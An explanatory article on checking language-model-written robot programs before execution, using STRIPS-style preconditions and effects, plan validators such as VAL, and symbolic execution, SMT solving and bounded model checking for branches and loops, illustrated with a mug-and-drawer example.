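# Symbolic verification of robot control code written by language models

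## What is a procedural error, and why look for it before the robot moves?

Symbolic verification of robot control code tests a robot's program before the robot runs it. A tool goes through the program while keeping a short list of facts about the world, such as that the drawer is closed and the robot's hand is empty. At each step, it reports an error if the list is missing a fact the step requires. Robot planners have tracked facts and requirements this way since the early 1970s. The method has a new use because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write robot programs from typed requests, and these programs may reach the robot before anyone has read them.

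### How a language model writes a robot program

The robot comes with ready-made functions called skills, such as `grasp(mug)` or `open(drawer)`, which handle the motor control. It also has perception functions that report what its cameras see. The language model receives a prompt that names these functions, usually shows a few sample tasks with their programs, and ends with the new instruction. The model then writes a program for that instruction. Roboticists call whatever decides a robot's next action a "policy", so a program that does this is called a code policy.

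Earlier systems had the model choose from a list of ready-made skills. SayCan, from 2022, scored every available skill, ran the best one and then chose again, according to *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of coding agents that act in the physical world (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026). In September 2022, *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) had the model write whole Python programs. One example is a request to move a Coke can a bit to the right. A system that chooses from a list would need a ready-made skill for moving things a bit to the right. The generated program moves the gripper towards the can until the can is in it, reads the gripper's position, adds a small amount to one coordinate and releases the can at the new position. On simulated table-top tasks of several steps, with wording and objects that the prompt had not shown, such programs succeeded 80%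 of the time, compared with 64% for a model that planned in ordinary sentences.

Before running each program, Liang and colleagues checked it for import statements, special variables that begin with two underscores, and calls to `exec` and `eval`, two Python functions that run arbitrary text as code. These checks protect the computer, but they don't test whether the drawer is open when the robot reaches into it. Liang and colleagues also conceded that nobody could tell in advance whether a program was correct, and that their method assumes every instruction is feasible.

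*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) came closer to checking the steps. Its prompt looks like the top of a Python file, with import lines for the actions the robot can perform, a list of the objects in the room, and a few finished tasks. The programs the language model writes in response contain assertions, lines that test a condition and apply a remedy if it is false. Before putting salmon in the microwave, the program asserts that the salmon is in the robot's hands, that the robot is near the microwave and that the door is open. If the door is closed, the program opens it.

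A checker would need these conditions, but ProgPrompt tested them while the program was running. In its simulated households, the language model read a description of the scene and answered whether each assertion held. With GPT-3, assertions raised the share of fully completed tasks from 28% to 34%, a difference within the variation between runs. Singh and colleagues left the assertions out on their real robot arm because of uncertainty about the real scene. With Codex, the best model, the simulated environment could carry out 90% of the individual actions, but only 40% of the tasks succeeded, so a program can fail even when almost all of its steps are possible.

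Current systems follow the same basic scheme with much stronger models. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on seven manipulation tasks, such as stacking cubes and passing an object between two arms. The models succeeded most often when the library contained high-level skills designed by people, and less often when they had to build the same behaviour from low-level functions, such as one that computes joint angles for a given hand position. Programs written by human experts succeeded 88.5% of the time, and no model matched that rate when it had to write its program in one go.

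That gap has since narrowed, at least when the model is allowed repeated attempts. Li and colleagues report 99.0% on the same benchmark for OpenRUA, a system that gives the coding agent Claude Code little more than a terminal and the robot's message interface. The agent can check what happened and revise its code, and the simulator pauses while it computes its next step, so the two results are not directly comparable.

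*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, HexaAnything, which builds the checks into the program. One piece of code records the objects, their relations and the progress of the task. A separate piece plans, calls the robot's tools, verifies the results and recovers from failures. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot that closes an oven with one ingredient still outside. A program that lists what is in the oven has a record that would show this mistake, whereas a neural network that maps camera images straight to movements does not.

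### Procedural errors and three other faults

Take a one-armed robot that has to put a mug into a closed drawer, and suppose that the model writes this:

```python
grasp("mug")
open("drawer")
place("mug", "drawer")
```

These lines are valid Python, and each skill may work well by itself. But when the robot tries to open the drawer, its only hand is holding the mug. This is a procedural error, a mistake in a program's choice of steps, their order, or what it applies them to. Swapping the first two lines fixes it.

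*Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for models that plan household tasks, distinguishes missing steps, steps in the wrong order, unnecessary steps, and actions that an object does not allow. By its definitions, the mug program has steps in the wrong order, because the hand was empty earlier but no longer is. If the hand had never been empty, the error would count as a missing step.

Models make such errors in practice. Chen and Huang (2023), in *Forgetful Large Language Models*, asked three models of that year to program a robot arm to pick up a graduated cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put the cylinder back. Each model had ten attempts, and none of the thirty programs completed the task. One program releases the cylinder at the beaker, then moves the empty gripper to where the cylinder belongs. The program is valid code, so no error message appears, and the mistake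 becomes visible only once the cylinder is misplaced or broken.

Longer tasks leave more room for procedural errors. *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses scenarios that need up to 116 calls to the robot's functions, and a single misplaced call can spoil every step after it.

It helps to keep procedural errors apart from three other things that go wrong with robot programs.

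Some code does not run. One program in Chen and Huang's experiment called a nonexistent function, `move_and_place_object`, and Python's interpreter catches this kind of mistake on its own. A misspelt object name is harder to notice. `grasp("mgu")` is valid Python because the interpreter treats the name as ordinary text, so finding the mistake requires a list of the objects in the room.

Sometimes the program calls the right skill on the right object at the right moment, but the movement misses. In an example from Li and colleagues, a robot's fingers close beside the handle of a moka pot because its grasp routine aimed at the centre of the pot in the camera image. The fingers missed by a few centimetres, and a list of facts about mugs and drawers doesn't record such distances.

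In other cases the model misinterprets the instruction. *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots* (Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in which the robot visits every office, offers a cupcake, a ham sandwich, a donut or beef jerky, and reports how many people chose something savoury. A program that counts donuts as savoury could visit all the offices correctly and still report the wrong number.

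These kinds of fault are sometimes hard to separate. Fu and colleagues contrast coding errors, such as a crash, with physical failures, such as an unstable grasp, and the mug program fits neither description. Hu and colleagues sort failures into Python errors, actions that the robot cannot carry out, and unmet requirements of the task. Procedural errors occur in both of the last two groups. Picking up a second object with a full hand is wrong in any task, but skipping an office is wrong only because the instruction said "every office", so rules about the robot's skills cannot catch it. A checker therefore needs those rules and, for errors like the skipped office, a specification, which is a written statement of what the task requires. If the specification contains the misunderstanding about donuts, the checker will pass the program.

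### The vocabulary of a symbolic check

To find the error in the mug program without a robot, a tool needs a way to describe the world and a rule for each skill.

The description consists of predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of particular objects, such as `Holding(mug)` or `Open(drawer)`. The set of predicates that are true at one moment is the symbolic state, which replaces positions, forces and camera images. When the mug task begins, the state might contain a single relevant fact, `HandEmpty`. Since `Open(drawer)` is not listed, most checkers treat it as false under the closed-world assumption, which counts any unlisted fact as false.

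The rule for a skill has two parts. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before a program may call the skill, and its effects are the facts that the skill makes true or false when it works as intended. The preconditions and effects of all the robot's skills together form the action model. For the mug robot it could look like this:

| Skill | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| `grasp(x)` | `HandEmpty` | `Holding(x)` becomes true, `HandEmpty` becomes false |
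| `open(d)` | `HandEmpty` | `Open(d)` becomes true |
| `place(x, d)` | `Holding(x)` and `Open(d)` | `In(x, d)` and `HandEmpty` become true, `Holding(x)` becomes false |

The first line of the program makes `HandEmpty` false, but the second line requires it to be true, so a checker that updates the state after each step stops at the second line.

This format goes back to STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971. Kim and colleagues still use a version of it, in which the robot's symbolic model of its world consists of objects, predicates, and actions with preconditions and effects. In *Towards Reliable Code-as-Policies*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) likewise define each skill by its preconditions and effects, with predicates such as `is_locked(drawer)`.

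The same rules often also appear in the model's prompt. Hu and colleagues give the model eight skills with short comments, which say that the robot can hold only one object at a time and can put down only what it is holding. But Chen and Huang found that their models overlooked such information even when explicitly told to treat all of it as fact. Today's models use the information in a prompt far more reliably, but a prompt still cannot enforce a rule, whereas a checker blocks every program that violates a rule in its action model.

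So few facts leave out most of the physical world. For example, `Holding(mug)` is true whether the grip is firm or the mug is about to slip.

### Why the timing matters

A software developer can run a faulty program, read the error message and try again with almost no harm done. Running faulty code on a robot may cause physical damage. Gao and colleagues point out that physical actions can be irreversible. One can reopen an oven to add a missing ingredient, but not repair a broken glass cylinder.

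Some evidence suggests that coding agents do better when they can undo their actions. Li and colleagues report on Embodied First Exam, a benchmark of 391 core tasks for coding agents on simulated robots. An agent running GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 28% of the tests when it had only the robot's sensors to rely on, and on 53% when it could return to saved states of the simulation an unlimited number of times. Real robots have no saved states, so somebody has to put the objects back or build a mechanism that does.

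Physical trials also take time. Li and colleagues report that coding agents on a station with two real arms needed between about 1.5 hours (storing blocks) and about 45 hours (pushing a T-shaped block into position) to first succeed at a task. Much of that time probably went into grasping and contact, and a symbolic check would not have saved it. But the figures do show how slow it is to discover by physical trial that two lines are in the wrong order.

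A symbolic check compares a few facts at each step. For a short program, this takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary computer and requires neither the robot nor a 3D model of the room. Hu and colleagues chose symbolic simulation because detailed 3D simulations take a long time to build and are not essential for checking a program's logic. Someone still has to write the action model before the check can run.

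Checking before the robot moves also leaves time to fix errors. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, review an experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks. Of its first plans for 100 problems, 40 were valid. A symbolic checker reported the errors it found, and GPT-4 revised the rejected plans, eventually bringing the number of valid plans to 88 before any blocks were moved. The experiment tested plans rather than program code, and GPT-4 is now an old model, but the checking method is the same.

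Physics simulation and monitoring during the run can catch some of the same errors as a symbolic check before execution. The symbolic check uses only the program, the rules and a description of the starting situation, and it can block the program before the robot moves. Physics simulation computes motion and contact in a virtual copy of the workplace, so it also exposes faults that have no symbolic counterpart. In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol* (2026), for example, a wrong release height came to light only when the program ran in an industrial robot simulator. Monitoring follows the real robot and can stop it or start a repair, but it depends on a sign that something is wrong. The repair system in *Creating and Repairing Robot Programs in Open-World Domains* (2024) reacts only when the robot's software or a person reports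 an error, and a gripper that opens on command above a beaker reports none.

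## How does stepping through a program on symbolic state find an error?

Besides the program, the checker needs the action model, the goal and the facts that hold at the start. In forward simulation, it updates the facts after each call and compares them with the goal at the end.

### The update rule

Let s be the symbolic state, which is a set of facts. Every call a has three sets of its own: pre(a) contains its preconditions, add(a) the facts it makes true, and del(a) the facts it makes false. The program may make the call if the state contains every precondition:

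pre(a) ⊆ s

The state after the call is

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

The backslash means "without", and ∪ merges two sets. The checker removes the facts that a call deletes, adds the facts that it adds and leaves the rest unchanged. When no calls remain, the program has reached its goal g if g ⊆ s.

The rule comes from *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), which describes each of its robot's actions by a precondition, a delete list and an add list. In its example, `push(k, m, n)`, the robot pushes object k from place m to place n. The precondition is that the robot and the object are both at m. The delete list contains those two facts, and the add list contains the facts that both are at n.

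STRIPS was a planner, so it had to search for a sequence of actions that led to the goal, whereas a checker already has the sequence and only replays it. The states in STRIPS could also contain general statements in logic, for instance that an object in one place is not in another, and a theorem prover worked out whether a precondition followed from them. A checker whose state is a plain set of facts about named objects can look the precondition up.

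Before STRIPS, a problem solver by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom for each relation that an action did not change, such as one stating that objects stay put when the robot moves. After every move, the program might have to prove again that box B was where it had been. This difficulty is known as the frame problem. In a technical note of October 1970, also titled *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) avoided it by naming only the relations an action affects and assuming that all others stay the same.

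Under this convention, any fact missing from the delete list stays in the state, so whoever writes the rules must list every fact that an action makes false. Facts that depend on other facts are easy to forget. If two boxes stand side by side and the robot pushes one away, they are no longer neighbours, but the delete list of `push` contains only positions. Fikes and Nilsson therefore stored each derived fact with the basic facts it depended on, so that the program could check whether the derived fact still held.

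The order of deleting and adding matters when the same fact is on both lists. A push that ends where it began, `push(box, a, a)`, both deletes and adds the fact that the box is at `a`. The box is still at `a` if the checker deletes first, whereas adding first would leave the state with no location for the box.

### The mug program, call by call

Here is the mug program again, with a last line that closes the drawer:

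```python
grasp("mug")
open("drawer")
place_in("mug", "drawer")
close("drawer")
```

At the start, the facts are `HandEmpty`, `On(mug, table)` and `Closed(drawer)`. The goal is `In(mug, drawer)` and `Closed(drawer)`. The action model needs a little more detail than before, because it now has to keep track of the table and of closing:

| Skill | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `grasp(x)` | `HandEmpty`, `On(x, table)` | `HandEmpty`, `On(x, table)` | `Holding(x)` |
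| `open(d)` | `HandEmpty`, `Closed(d)` | `Closed(d)` | `Open(d)` |
| `place_in(x, d)` | `Holding(x)`, `Open(d)` | `Holding(x)` | `In(x, d)`, `HandEmpty` |
| `close(d)` | `HandEmpty`, `Open(d)` | `Open(d)` | `Closed(d)` |

The checker gets as far as the second call:

| Step | Call | State before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `grasp(mug)` | `HandEmpty`, `On(mug, table)`, `Closed(drawer)` | allowed |
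| 2 | `open(drawer)` | `Holding(mug)`, `Closed(drawer)` | error: `HandEmpty` is missing |

If the program opens the drawer first, every call finds its preconditions:

| Step | Call | State before the call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `open(drawer)` | `HandEmpty`, `On(mug, table)`, `Closed(drawer)` | allowed |
| 2 | `grasp(mug)` | `HandEmpty`, `On(mug, table)`, `Open(drawer)` | allowed |
| 3 | `place_in(mug, drawer)` | `Holding(mug)`, `Open(drawer)` | allowed |
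| 4 | `close(drawer)` | `In(mug, drawer)`, `HandEmpty`, `Open(drawer)` | allowed |
| End | | `In(mug, drawer)`, `HandEmpty`, `Closed(drawer)` | goal reached |

Both programs contain the same four calls, so both would pass if the checker tested only whether each skill exists and suits its object. The faulty one fails because the checker also keeps track of the first call's effect when it checks the second.

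The goal test catches mistakes that precondition checks miss. Without its last line, the corrected program makes three calls, all with their preconditions met, and ends with the drawer open. Only comparing the final state with the goal shows that the task is unfinished.

### What a plan validator reports

Planning researchers had built tools for this job long before language models wrote robot code. The standard one is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). It reads action models and tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a common format that dates from 1998 and has STRIPS-style actions at its core. In its first use, at the 2002 planning competition, VAL checked several thousand plans from the competing programs. In VAL's terms, a plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and valid if the goal also holds at the end. VAL can also handle actions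 that take time and quantities that change continuously, such as a battery's charge, though the mug program needs neither.

By default, VAL states only that a plan has failed. In verbose mode, it names the actions that failed. It can also produce a typeset report with an account of each step, a chart of when each action runs and advice on repairs.

VAL breaks a failed precondition into its parts and lists those that the current state does not satisfy. Howey and colleagues give the example of a factory machine whose long and complicated start condition fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. VAL lists all the missing facts if the precondition requires several together, and advises making at least one true if the precondition offers alternatives. For the mug program, the advice at step 2 would be to make `HandEmpty` true.

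In general, this advice doesn't specify which action should make the fact true. The robot could open the drawer before grasping the mug, or it could put the mug back on the table, open the drawer and pick the mug up again. Both repairs would pass, but the second wastes two movements.

*Plan Validation and Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Operations* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2005) used VAL to check plans for the robot arm on Beagle 2, a Mars lander that had failed on arrival in December 2003. In its example, an operator wants the arm to photograph a rock named "peanuts", first with a stereo camera and then with a microscope. VAL rejected the plan because the microscope was neither in focus nor in position at the rock. Only one action could focus it, so VAL inserted that action, along with an arm movement. The focusing action had an unmet precondition of its own, but VAL was designed not to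 repair its own repairs, so that the operator could accept, reject or change each suggestion.

Some systems in which a model writes the plan now include validators of this kind. Kim and colleagues name VAL as a tool for the forward simulation in their robot-programming system. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) runs a PDDL validator on a plan before a simulated household robot carries it out, and returns the validator's messages to the model. These messages report undefined objects, unmet preconditions and unmet goals. The misspelt name in `grasp("mgu")` would be reported as an undefined object.

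A checker can have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the plan checker VAL could accept wrong plans. If an action required the fact `P(OA, OB)`, VAL accepted `P(O, AOB)` instead, probably because it ran the names together before comparing them. The bug had not shown up on any of the competition problems they tried. They wrote their own validator and proved in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that it follows the definition of a valid plan. The definition of applying an action takes three lines in Isabelle, compared with 75 lines of code in VAL, so a person can read it and judge whether it is the right rule. The proof doesn't cover the part of the validator that reads the input files.

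### Stopping at the first error or carrying on

Once a call has failed, the update rule no longer defines the next state. *PPS* (Scala, Percassi and Vallati, 2026) describes a validator that stops there. It reports the action that failed, lists the unmet goals and estimates how far away the goal is. In the paper's sample output, an action for one train is impossible at time 290, and the unmet goals concern that train and another. The list needs careful reading, because actions that the validator never reached might have achieved some of those goals.

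The alternative is to continue after an error. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, with a checking engine they built to train a planning model. The engine applies a call's effects if the call's preconditions hold, and otherwise logs an error and moves on.

Under this policy, the faulty mug program produces three errors. `open(drawer)` fails because the hand is full, so its effects never enter the state and the drawer stays closed. `place_in(mug, drawer)` then fails because it requires `Open(drawer)`. `close(drawer)` fails because the hand still holds the mug and the drawer is not open. The goal test also fails because `In(mug, drawer)` is missing. All four failures come from one fault in the order of the calls, and fixing each one separately could easily make the program worse.

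A checker could also record the error and apply the effects anyway, as if the drawer had opened. The mug program would then produce a single error report, but the state might become impossible. For example, after two grasps in a row, a one-handed robot would be holding two objects, and later calls could pass only because of that.

Stopping at the first error can hide unrelated faults. Suppose the mug program has a fifth line that grasps a spoon, and the spoon is not on the table. A checker that stops at step 2 doesn't report the missing spoon until someone has fixed the drawer and run the check again. A checker that continues without the missing effects reports a fourth error for both a full hand and a missing spoon, although only the missing spoon is a new problem. A person or model repairing the program can trust the first error, because the checker derived it from a state the program could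 reach, but can use later errors only as hints.

Shi and colleagues had good reason to continue after an error, because they use the result as a training signal and want to distinguish a plan that nearly works from a hopeless one. They record a "Strict Pass" if a plan meets all goals without an error, and an "Engine Pass" if it meets all goals, even with errors. The corrected mug program with a redundant second `open("drawer")` would get only an Engine Pass, because the second opening fails when the drawer is no longer closed, but everything after it works.

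Their reward for a plan starts at −0.5 and adds 2.5 times the share of goals met. It subtracts 1 if there was any error and adds 0.5 if the plan met every goal. The corrected program would score 2.5, and the version with the redundant opening 1.5. The faulty program would score −0.25. It meets half of its goal, a closed drawer, only because the robot never opened the drawer. A program that did nothing would score 0.75. This partial credit depends heavily on which facts the goal lists.

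### What a pass proves

If the corrected program passes, does the mug end up in the drawer? It does if four premises hold:

- The starting state is true. Every fact on the list holds in the room, and every fact that the vocabulary can express but the list omits is false.
- Every skill succeeds whenever its preconditions hold.
- Every skill has exactly its stated effects. It makes the added facts true and the deleted facts false, and it changes no other fact that the vocabulary can express.
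- Nothing else changes those facts while the program runs. Nobody shuts the drawer while the robot is reaching for the mug.

The proof is by induction on the calls. It shows that the checker's list matches the world before the first call, and that if the list matches before a call, it still matches after that call.

The first part is the premise about the starting state. For the second, we assume that the list matches the world just before some call a. The program passed, so the checker found all of pre(a) on the list. The preconditions therefore hold in the world, the call is allowed, and the skill succeeds. Because the skill has exactly its stated effects, the facts in del(a) become false, the facts in add(a) become true, and all others stay the same. The update rule makes the same changes to the list. Since nothing else interferes, the list still matches the world when the next call begins.

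The same argument applies to each call in turn, so the list still matches the world after the last call. The list then contains the goal, so the goal holds in the world.

Vladimir Lifschitz published a theorem of this kind for STRIPS in 1987, and Abdulaziz and Lammich checked a version of it in Isabelle. Their proof, in the file *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*, also proceeds by induction on the plan. It assumes that the starting list is true of the starting state and that every action description is "sound", which combines the premises about success and exact effects. The fourth premise is built into the mathematics, where only actions can change a state. The induction is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, but the premises often fail on real machines, so whether they hold for a particular robot has to be determined by observation.

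Some departures from the premises don't let a faulty program pass. The rules in the mug example only require facts to be present, never absent, so if the checker misses a true fact, the worst outcome is that it blocks a good program. If a rule required an absence, for example that the drawer is not locked, an incomplete starting list could let a faulty program pass.

A missing deletion is more dangerous. Suppose the action model omits the fact that `grasp` makes `HandEmpty` false. The original program then passes all four steps and reaches the goal in the symbolic state, even though its calls are in the wrong order, because the checker is correctly applying wrong rules.

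If the premises hold, a rejection proves that a precondition is false at that point in the program, but the skill might still have worked. A robot with a mug in its gripper may be able to hook the drawer open with a free finger. The action model forbids the attempt, perhaps for good reason, and the checker enforces that rule without estimating the chance of success.

### What the check costs

Checking the corrected mug program takes twenty operations: eight lookups for preconditions, ten changes to the state and two lookups for the goal. With the facts stored in a hash table, the time for each operation hardly depends on how many facts there are, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of calls. At the same rate, a program with 116 calls, the most in Kim and colleagues' scenarios, would take about 520 operations. Rules about every object of a kind, such as "all the cups are in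 the cupboard", take longer to check because the checker has to go through the cups.

Finding a program is far harder than checking one, because a checker follows only the sequence it receives. If a robot could make any of ten calls at each step, there would be ten billion possible programs of ten calls. Fikes and Nilsson designed their search to avoid trying every applicable action.

Measured times are consistent with the count. In Abdulaziz and Lammich's tests on plans for problems from past competitions, VAL took at most 0.63 seconds and their verified validator at most 5 seconds. VAL crashed on 111 of the problems, so its maximum may leave out the slowest cases. A third validator, written to follow the definition closely rather than to run fast, took up to 51 seconds. Shi and colleagues report that their engine responds within milliseconds, which made it practical to score eight attempts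 at each task throughout training.

These figures are for one fixed sequence of calls. A program with branches and loops can produce many sequences, and the checker must cover each one separately or handle several at once.

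## How can code with branches, loops and sensor readings be checked?

To apply the update rule, a checker has to know which call comes next. A fixed list gives the order, but in a program the next call may depend on a sensor reading that doesn't exist until the robot has moved. A loop may run three times in one building and twelve in another, and the `item` in `grasp(item)` may be whatever the camera has just found. Checking is also limited in principle, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Practical checkers examine only some of the possible runs, or restrict what the model may write.

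A single branch is enough to cause trouble in the mug program:

```python
grasp("mug")
if is_closed("drawer"):
    open("drawer")
place_in("mug", "drawer")
close("drawer")
```

Opening the drawer only if it is closed looks like sensible caution. Under the action model used so far, the result depends on how the drawer starts:

| Line | Call | Drawer starts open | Drawer starts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
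| 1 | `grasp(mug)` | allowed | allowed |
| 2 | `is_closed(drawer)` | false | true |
| 3 | `open(drawer)` | skipped | error: `HandEmpty` is missing |
| 4 | `place_in(mug, drawer)` | allowed | not reached |
| 5 | `close(drawer)` | allowed | not reached |
| End | | goal reached | |

A checker that tests this program only with the drawer open will pass it, but the program fails the first time it runs with the drawer closed.

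### Reading the calls from the syntax tree

Python parses a program into a syntax tree, a nested structure that records which call sits inside which branch or loop. A tool can extract the skill calls from this tree and pass them as a list to a plan validator. Ahn and colleagues use a similar method. Their system parses the generated program into a sequence of skill calls, and a PDDL planner then tests whether each call is possible.

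For the program above, the list would be `grasp`, `open`, `place_in`, `close`. If the drawer starts closed, the validator finds the right error. If it starts open, the validator rejects the program at `open`, even though the robot would have skipped that call. If the program had an `else` branch, the list would contain the calls from both branches, in a sequence that no run could produce. A flat list also omits values that the program computes as it runs. For example, the tree for `for item in visible_objects(): grasp(item)` contains one `grasp` call and no object names.

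The tree is still useful for simpler checks. *SkillComposer* describes a robot programming system whose validator checks that a program is well formed, uses only available functions and gives each function valid arguments (*SkillComposer*, 2026). The branching mug program would pass all three checks, like the faulty list of calls earlier.

### Running the program with stand-in skills

Another technique leaves the program as it is and replaces the robot. The checker runs the code in an ordinary Python interpreter, but each skill is a stand-in that updates a set of facts and moves nothing:

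```python
def open(d):
    for fact in ["HandEmpty", f"Closed({d})"]:
        if fact not in state:
            raise PreconditionError(f"open({d}) needs {fact}")
    state.remove(f"Closed({d})")
    state.add(f"Open({d})")

def is_closed(d):
    return f"Closed({d})" in state
```

The interpreter handles variables, arithmetic, helper functions and loops, so the checker doesn't have to treat them specially. Several systems work this way, including *Predictive Code Worlds* (Wang, Mai and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent runs its programs on a model of their effects before trying them in a simulator.

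Each run follows one path through the program, so the starting world affects which branches are checked. The benchmark by Hu and colleagues gives every task several worlds, each listing the rooms, objects and people, and how those people answer questions. In a task where the robot has to invite Alice to lunch, she accepts in one world and declines in another, and a program has to behave correctly in both.

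Before a real run, the possible worlds are harder to list, because the robot may not know where people and movable objects are. Hu and colleagues kept the permanent facts, such as the rooms, filled in the rest at random, and ran each program five times. If the drawer in the mug program were equally likely to be open or closed, there would be about a 3% chance that all five runs would start with it open and miss the fault.

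*Robo-Instruct* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) builds the simulated world while the program is running. The simulator begins with little more than the robot's position. When a program first calls `is_in_room("apple")`, the simulator adds an apple to its records and decides at random whether it is in the room. Facts can be true, false or undefined, so the simulator does not make the closed-world assumption. For example, after the robot picks up an apple, it is undefined whether the room contains another. The simulator also rejects a program that picks up the "apple" and then tries to drive to it, because the first call establishes that "apple" is an object and the second needs a location.

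The system ran each program 100 times to cover its branches, and it rejected one that looks harmless. In that program, the robot goes from room to room collecting toys and carries each one to the living room, but puts it down only if the living room has no toy yet. The robot delivers the first toy. When it brings the second, there is already a toy in the living room, so it keeps holding the one it brought. In the third room, it tries to pick up another toy while its hand is still full.

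Robo-Instruct filters training examples for small models. For CodeLlama 7B, adding the program check to a simpler filter cut the share of test programs with execution errors from 23% to 14%. The share of correct programs rose from 58% to 64%, or from 60% to 64% when the model always output its most likely next word.

Random runs are good at finding common faults but often miss those that require a rare combination of readings. If a fault appears only when ten independent yes-or-no readings match one particular combination, a single random run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of triggering it. A hundred runs would miss it about 91% of the time.

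Loops that wait for an event cause a different problem. A program may make a robot circle a lobby until a person appears. If nobody ever appears in the simulated world, the loop never ends, so the checker needs a time limit. When a loop reaches that limit, the checker can't distinguish one that can never end from one that is still waiting for its event.

### Following every path

To avoid depending on luck, a checker can explore both sides of every branch. It first converts the program into a control-flow graph. Each node is a stretch of code without branches, and each arrow shows where the program can go next. The checker starts at the entry with the known facts and applies the update rule along the arrows. When it reaches a condition that the facts don't show to be true or false, it copies the state and follows each side separately. For the mug program, it would add `Closed(drawer)` to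 one copy and `Open(drawer)` to the other, and report the error in the first copy.

Software engineers use the same idea in symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for unknown inputs. Its main difficulty is path explosion. As *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) explains, each further branch can double the number of paths, so n branches give up to 2ⁿ. Take a program that passes ten drawers and has an independent `if` for each:

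2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths

A symbolic check can still manage ten branches, which give 1,024 paths. At 50 operations per path, that is about 51,000 operations, which take well under a second. But twenty branches give more than a million paths, and thirty give more than a billion. A loop over thirty rooms with one `if` inside has that many paths in just a few lines of code.

Some paths are impossible, and the checker can drop them. If a program tests twice whether the drawer is closed and does nothing in between, only two of the four combinations of results can occur. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) gives a numerical example where one path would require the same number to be both at most 0 and greater than 1.

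Merging states can save far more work. Suppose the program opens each of the ten drawers if it is closed, this time with an empty hand. After the first `if`, the drawer is open whichever branch ran, so the two states are identical and the checker can continue with one of them. It therefore checks only two short branches per drawer, twenty in all, although the program has 1,024 paths.

If the two sides of a branch end in different states, the checker can keep both, but then the number of states grows again. Or it can keep only the facts that hold on both sides, which is quick but makes it reject some correct programs. Suppose a robot picks up a cup if it sees one, and later puts the cup down if it saw one. The merged state doesn't contain `Holding(cup)`, so the checker rejects the program even though it is correct.

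### Handing the paths to a solver

A checker can describe all the paths through the code in a single formula instead of following them one at a time. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) then checks whether any values make the formula true. The formula is written to be true only when something goes wrong, so a solution is a counterexample.

In the mug program, let c mean that the drawer is closed at the start, and let h₁ mean that the hand is empty after line 1. The program reaches `open` only if c is true, and the call violates its precondition if h₁ is false:

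c ∧ ¬h₁

The sign ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Grasping the mug makes h₁ false, so the formula is true when c is true. The solver returns a closed drawer, the case that the lucky test missed. If the program instead grasps the mug after the `if`, the formula uses h₀, which is true because the hand is free at the start. Then c ∧ ¬h₀ has no solution, so `open` can't fail for lack of a free hand.

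With suitable encodings, the formula grows roughly with the length of the program rather than with the number of paths. The solver may still need exponential time in the worst case, but it is often much faster. It can also handle arithmetic, for example to check whether the robot could ever drive further than the free space in front of it. Ahn and colleagues use an SMT solver to compare the whole program with a specification that the language model has derived from the instruction, before they extract the sequence of calls. The solver returns the parts that don't match, such as a wrong argument.

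A formula has a fixed length, but the number of times a loop runs may vary, so bounded model checking sets a limit on the iterations it encodes. With a bound of three, the checker writes out the loop body three times and encodes the result. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), a guide to a verification tool for ordinary software, describes the tool's three possible verdicts. FALSE means the tool has found a violation. TRUE means it has found none and has unrolled every loop completely. UNKNOWN means it has found none so far, but some loop could run past the bound.

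With a bound of two, the checker finds no fault in the toy-collecting program, because the robot first reaches for a toy with a full hand in the third room. Checking only k rounds cannot rule out faults that need more than k rounds, faults in the code after the loop on those longer runs, or a loop that never ends. The C checker described in *CBMC* (2023) has an option that adds a test at the end of the unrolled loop and reports a failure if another round would be possible.

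For many robot programs, the loop bound can be exact. A loop over the rooms of a twelve-room building runs twelve times, so a bound of twelve covers it completely for that building. But a `while` loop that waits for a sensor reading has no fixed number of iterations.

### Making the model write in a smaller language

A checker has fewer cases to handle if the model can't write arbitrary Python. In *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 wrote chemistry procedures in XDL, a language for laboratory robots with a fixed list of actions. The verifier checked that each action existed and had its required properties, and that the procedure declared all its equipment and chemicals.

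*An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for a mobile robot with twelve commands, such as `forward 2;` and `grasp bottle;`, and no branches or loops. For a test task that repeats "drive forward one metre and turn right" four times, the model has to write out all eight commands. Path explosion can't occur because every program is a fixed list of commands, but the language also can't express a program that opens the drawer only if it is closed.

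The "correctness guarantees" in the paper's title cover the form of the program, such as the spelling of commands and the number of arguments. A program with two grasps in a row would pass. With GPT-4o and no sample programs in the prompt, 23 of 25 programs passed the compiler, but only 17 did what the task required.

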